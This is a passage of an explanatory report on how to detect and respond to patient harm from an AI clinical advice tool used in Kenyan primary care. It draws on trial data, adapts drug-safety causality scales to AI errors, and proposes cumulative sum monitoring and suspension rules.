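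Better note-taking may explain part of the fall in errors. By the end of the study, clinicians with the AI wrote about 600 characters per visit and those without it about 490, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. In Kano, physicians who read only the notes judged the AI's help more favorably than those who had seen the patients. Two physicians who read the same Penda note agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the Penda study and took part in the analysis.

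In Penda's routine phone calls about a week after the visit, similar shares of patients said they were not feeling better (3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% of the others), but only 39% of patients answered. Other signs of dissatisfaction can be misleading. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

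#### An earlier version gave some harmful advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from AI Consult. Physicians judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the clinician's final notes at least partly followed it. The researchers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

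Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 99 random cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. Even if only the 37 visits with a major safety concern counted as harmful, the chance would have been about 8%. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards.

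### AI Consult in Kenya: what happened to patients

The randomised trial that followed, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes. Researchers gave the AI to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and analysed 9,347 of their patients, seen between April and July 2025. The outcomes included treatment failure, which meant, for example, that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care, had a missed diagnosis or died within 14 days.

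| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds were 23% lower with the AI, but the true effect could be anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. This seems to contradict the table, where the AI group did slightly worse. The discrepancy probably arises because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic did worse for other reasons, the raw percentages would make the AI look bad. The adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between officers.

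Officers with the AI again wrote better notes, which were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The trial therefore supports the earlier finding about notes but does not show that patients did better.

The comparison also revealed one possible harm that no one could have found in a single patient's file. Officers with the AI classified 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. The researchers suggest that the AI had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since the trial compared many outcomes.

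#### Red alerts and silent mistakes

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. It rated 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, 11 of them clearly so. This is reassuring about the alerts, but the review could not detect cases where the AI should have raised an alert and didn't. For example, the sample could not have included a visit where the AI showed green for a child with meningitis.

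Such errors were common in the 2025 study. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour the AI gave, or would have given, for that part of the visit.

| Last colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Green visits had fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, but still had many. The colour did not predict errors in the choice of tests.

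#### What no related harm can prove

There were 33 serious adverse events in the trial (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and reviewers judged that the AI had caused none of them. With no AI-caused events among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/4,693, or about one in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial's result is compatible with the AI seriously harming up to about 250 patients a year. If the reviewers recognised only half of the events the AI caused, the limit doubles.

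Comparing the groups avoids the need to judge each event, but the counts, 14 and 17, are small. The adjusted odds ratio for death or hospital admission was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that the AI nearly doubled the odds. There is little other evidence, since *From model failure to system harm* found no estimate in the literature of how often AI harms patients relative to how often people use it.

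The trial also left out people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom bad advice could be especially dangerous. And 14 days is too short to see the effects of untreated high blood pressure or missed TB.

### What the trial needed and ordinary clinics lack

Research assistants phoned every patient on days 3 and 14 without knowing which patients were in the AI group. If someone did not answer, the assistants tried again every day, for weeks if necessary. They lost touch with only about 1% of patients, although about twice as many were in the AI group (61) as in the other group (29). Two physicians from a panel of six read a summary of each possible treatment failure without knowing the patient's group, and a third settled disagreements. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

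Few ordinary clinics have staff to call patients, a spare panel of family physicians, or electronic notes that link each patient to the right clinician. Penda has all three, yet its routine calls reached only 39% of patients. During the trial, a faulty setting also briefly gave the AI to some officers in the comparison group, which affected 45 visits before the researchers corrected it. An ordinary clinic might not notice such an error.

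The trial was still too small to detect rare harms. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team considered a larger trial but decided it was impractical.

A ministry can estimate the harm an AI causes more cheaply, without phoning every patient, if it staggers the rollout and counts only the deaths and hospital admissions that registers already record. This will miss milder harm and deaths at home.

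### Judging a single case

Someone still has to decide what to do about an individual death. Drug safety offices face the same problem and commonly use six causality categories developed by WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs the global drug database. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) is the source of the drug criteria in the table. The last column is one way to adapt them to AI and is not part of the official scheme.

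| Category | Drug reaction | AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains it, and it eases when the patient stops the drug and, if tested, returns on restarting | The AI gave wrong advice, the clinician changed the plan because of it, and nothing else explains the harm |
| Probable | The timing fits and other causes are unlikely | The clinician followed wrong advice, and correct care would probably have prevented the harm |
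| Possible | The timing fits, but illness or another drug could explain it | The advice was wrong, but the patient might have come to harm anyway |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable and other causes are plausible | The clinician never saw the advice, or the harm came first |
| Conditional | More information is needed or on its way | The clinic has not yet sent its log |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | Nobody kept a log |

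Doctors can check whether a drug caused a rash by stopping it and giving it again. Switching off an AI can't undo the death of a patient whose illness it missed, but staff can safely enter the same case again to see whether it repeats the error. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) recommend something close to this in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. They also suggest testing each part of the system separately, since the fault may be in the camera or in other software. Because a language model's answers vary, staff should repeat the question perhaps 20 times, using the version that gave the original answer.

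Reproducing the AI's wrong answer proves that the AI has a fault, but not that the fault harmed the patient. When a clinician decides whether to act on the AI's advice, a reviewer also has to establish what the clinician had planned before the AI gave it, whether they saw it, and what they then changed. This is fairly easy for the first version of AI Consult, because Penda kept the notes from before and after the advice. Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) argue in *After harm involving AI* that investigators should reconstruct how the AI's output entered the clinician's decision, and that this may require new duties to keep logs.

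An infant in the AI group of the 2025 study died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI had raised several red alerts and recommended oxygen. The investigators could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the software did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them and red alerts did not appear reliably.

Reviewers also need to agree on what the AI is responsible for. In three other safety reports from that group, including one about a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy, the AI failed to suggest a safer alternative. The study does not count these as harm caused by the AI, because the clinicians made the mistakes. That is reasonable if the clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the tool, but its green tick may have stopped one of them from checking a guideline. When X-ray software replaces a human reader, a missed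 case is plainly the software's error.

In places with a high background rate of harm, many deaths will be classed as "possible", because the illness could also explain them. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a safety problem with a drug typically takes more than one report. Five "possible" deaths involving the same wrong advice would be a good reason to investigate further, even if no panel could be sure that the advice caused any one of them.

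### Adding up small signs with a cumulative sum chart

A deployer that reviews records every month needs to know when a few extra errors are probably not due to chance. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, adds up small excesses over the expected number of errors from month to month.

Suppose experts review 50 random AI-assisted visits a month. The deployer tolerates dangerous treatment plans in 4% of visits, or two of the 50, and wants to know if the number doubles to four. Each month, the reviewers add the number of dangerous plans to a running total and subtract three, which is halfway between two and four. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. If it reaches five, the deployer investigates.

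| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

No single month looks worrying, but the chart raises an alarm in month 8. If the true rate stayed at 4%, this rule would produce a false alarm about once in 19 years. If the rate doubled, the rule would take about five months on average to detect the change. A rule that raised an alarm only after seven dangerous plans in one month would produce about as few false alarms but take almost ten months to detect the doubling.

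Resetting the total to zero prevents a good year from offsetting later bad results and hiding a decline. The accepted rate should be one the deployer considers safe, not the rate in the AI's first few months.

If the deployer keeps a second chart for clinics without the tool and both charts rise together, it should first look for a shared cause, such as a shortage of medicines.

### When to investigate, restrict or suspend

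The deployer should agree on its rules before the first alarm. These are examples:

| Action | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The chart reaches its limit, or a panel rates the AI's role in a death "possible" or higher | Experts reread 100 similar records within a week, while the tool stays in use |
| Restrict | Staff can reproduce a dangerous error, or experts confirm it in two patients | The deployer blocks that kind of advice, returns to the previous version or requires a human check |
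| Suspend | The error is serious, no restriction would contain it, and care without the tool would be safer | Clinics switch to a written backup plan and contact patients who may have been affected |

A clinic network has to be ready to act on its own when a regulator has no power over the tool. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

The last condition for suspension is easy to overlook. Suppose a clinic with no one who can read X-rays screens 100 people with TB in a year. Its software used to find 80 of them but now finds only 60. If the clinic switches the software off and tests only people with a cough, it may find fewer than 40, since most people with TB report no cough. Lowering the software's threshold or going back to an earlier version would be much safer. Balendran and colleagues also warn against disabling a system without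 trying to correct it.

Suspending AI Consult would be far less risky, because a clinical officer would still see every patient. The trial did not show that patients did worse without the AI, so even a fairly weak suspicion of serious harm could justify a pause. If an advice line began telling women with heavy bleeding to stay at home, the deployer could replace every answer about bleeding with an instruction to go to a clinic and leave the rest of the service running.

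Good evidence of harm doesn't guarantee action. FEAST's monitoring committee stopped the trial early because of the deaths, after 3,141 of a planned 3,600 children had enrolled, according to *Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings*. The results came out in 2011, but Kiguli and colleagues complained that WHO's 2013 guidelines still recommended rapid fluids for children in shock. A deployer should therefore name one person, and a deputy, who can suspend the tool the same day. It should also decide what the tool must do before it returns to use, such as pass a test on 100 local cases of the kind it got wrong.

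### Spending 20 expert hours a month

Suppose an advice tool like AI Consult handles 100,000 visits a year, and the deployer can afford 20 hours of expert time a month. At five minutes per record, that pays for 240 reviews a month, or 2,880 a year. One way to divide them is:

| Use | Share of the time | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 1,200 reviews | 50 visits a month with the tool and 50 from clinics without it |
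| People the AI cleared | 1,200 reviews | 100 visits a month in which the AI raised no concern |
| Linked deaths | Equivalent of 480 reviews | 60 deaths soon after an AI-assisted visit, at 40 minutes each |

The cumulative sum chart uses the 50 random visits with the tool each month. Over a year, comparing 600 visits with the tool and 600 without it would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 8% of plans were dangerous in one group and 4% in the other. If every clinic already has the tool and the deployer can't keep a comparison group, all 100 monthly reviews can go to visits with the tool, which would let the chart detect a change sooner.

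Two weeks after the visit, someone other than the expert should phone each patient the AI cleared and add the answers to the record. At ten minutes a call, this takes about 17 hours a month. If the experts found no dangerous omission in 1,200 visits, the rate could still be 0.25%. If the AI raises no concern in half of all visits, that rate would mean 125 dangerous omissions a year.

In the 40 minutes for each death, two physicians each spend 15 minutes on the family's interview, and the other ten minutes go to the AI's log. Reviewing a death takes much longer than reviewing a case from the other samples, but it can find errors too rare to show up in those samples. Suppose the AI wrongly reassures ten patients a year with the same rare condition. The 1,200 reviews of cleared visits would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them. If all ten died within a month and their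 families reported the deaths, the panel would probably see most of them.

Having only one expert review each record is a compromise, so a second expert should at least reread every plan that the first calls dangerous, and a few that the first calls safe, using time left over in months with fewer deaths. If the chart raises an alarm, the deployer can use the next month's 240 reviews to examine the suspected fault and then return to the usual split.
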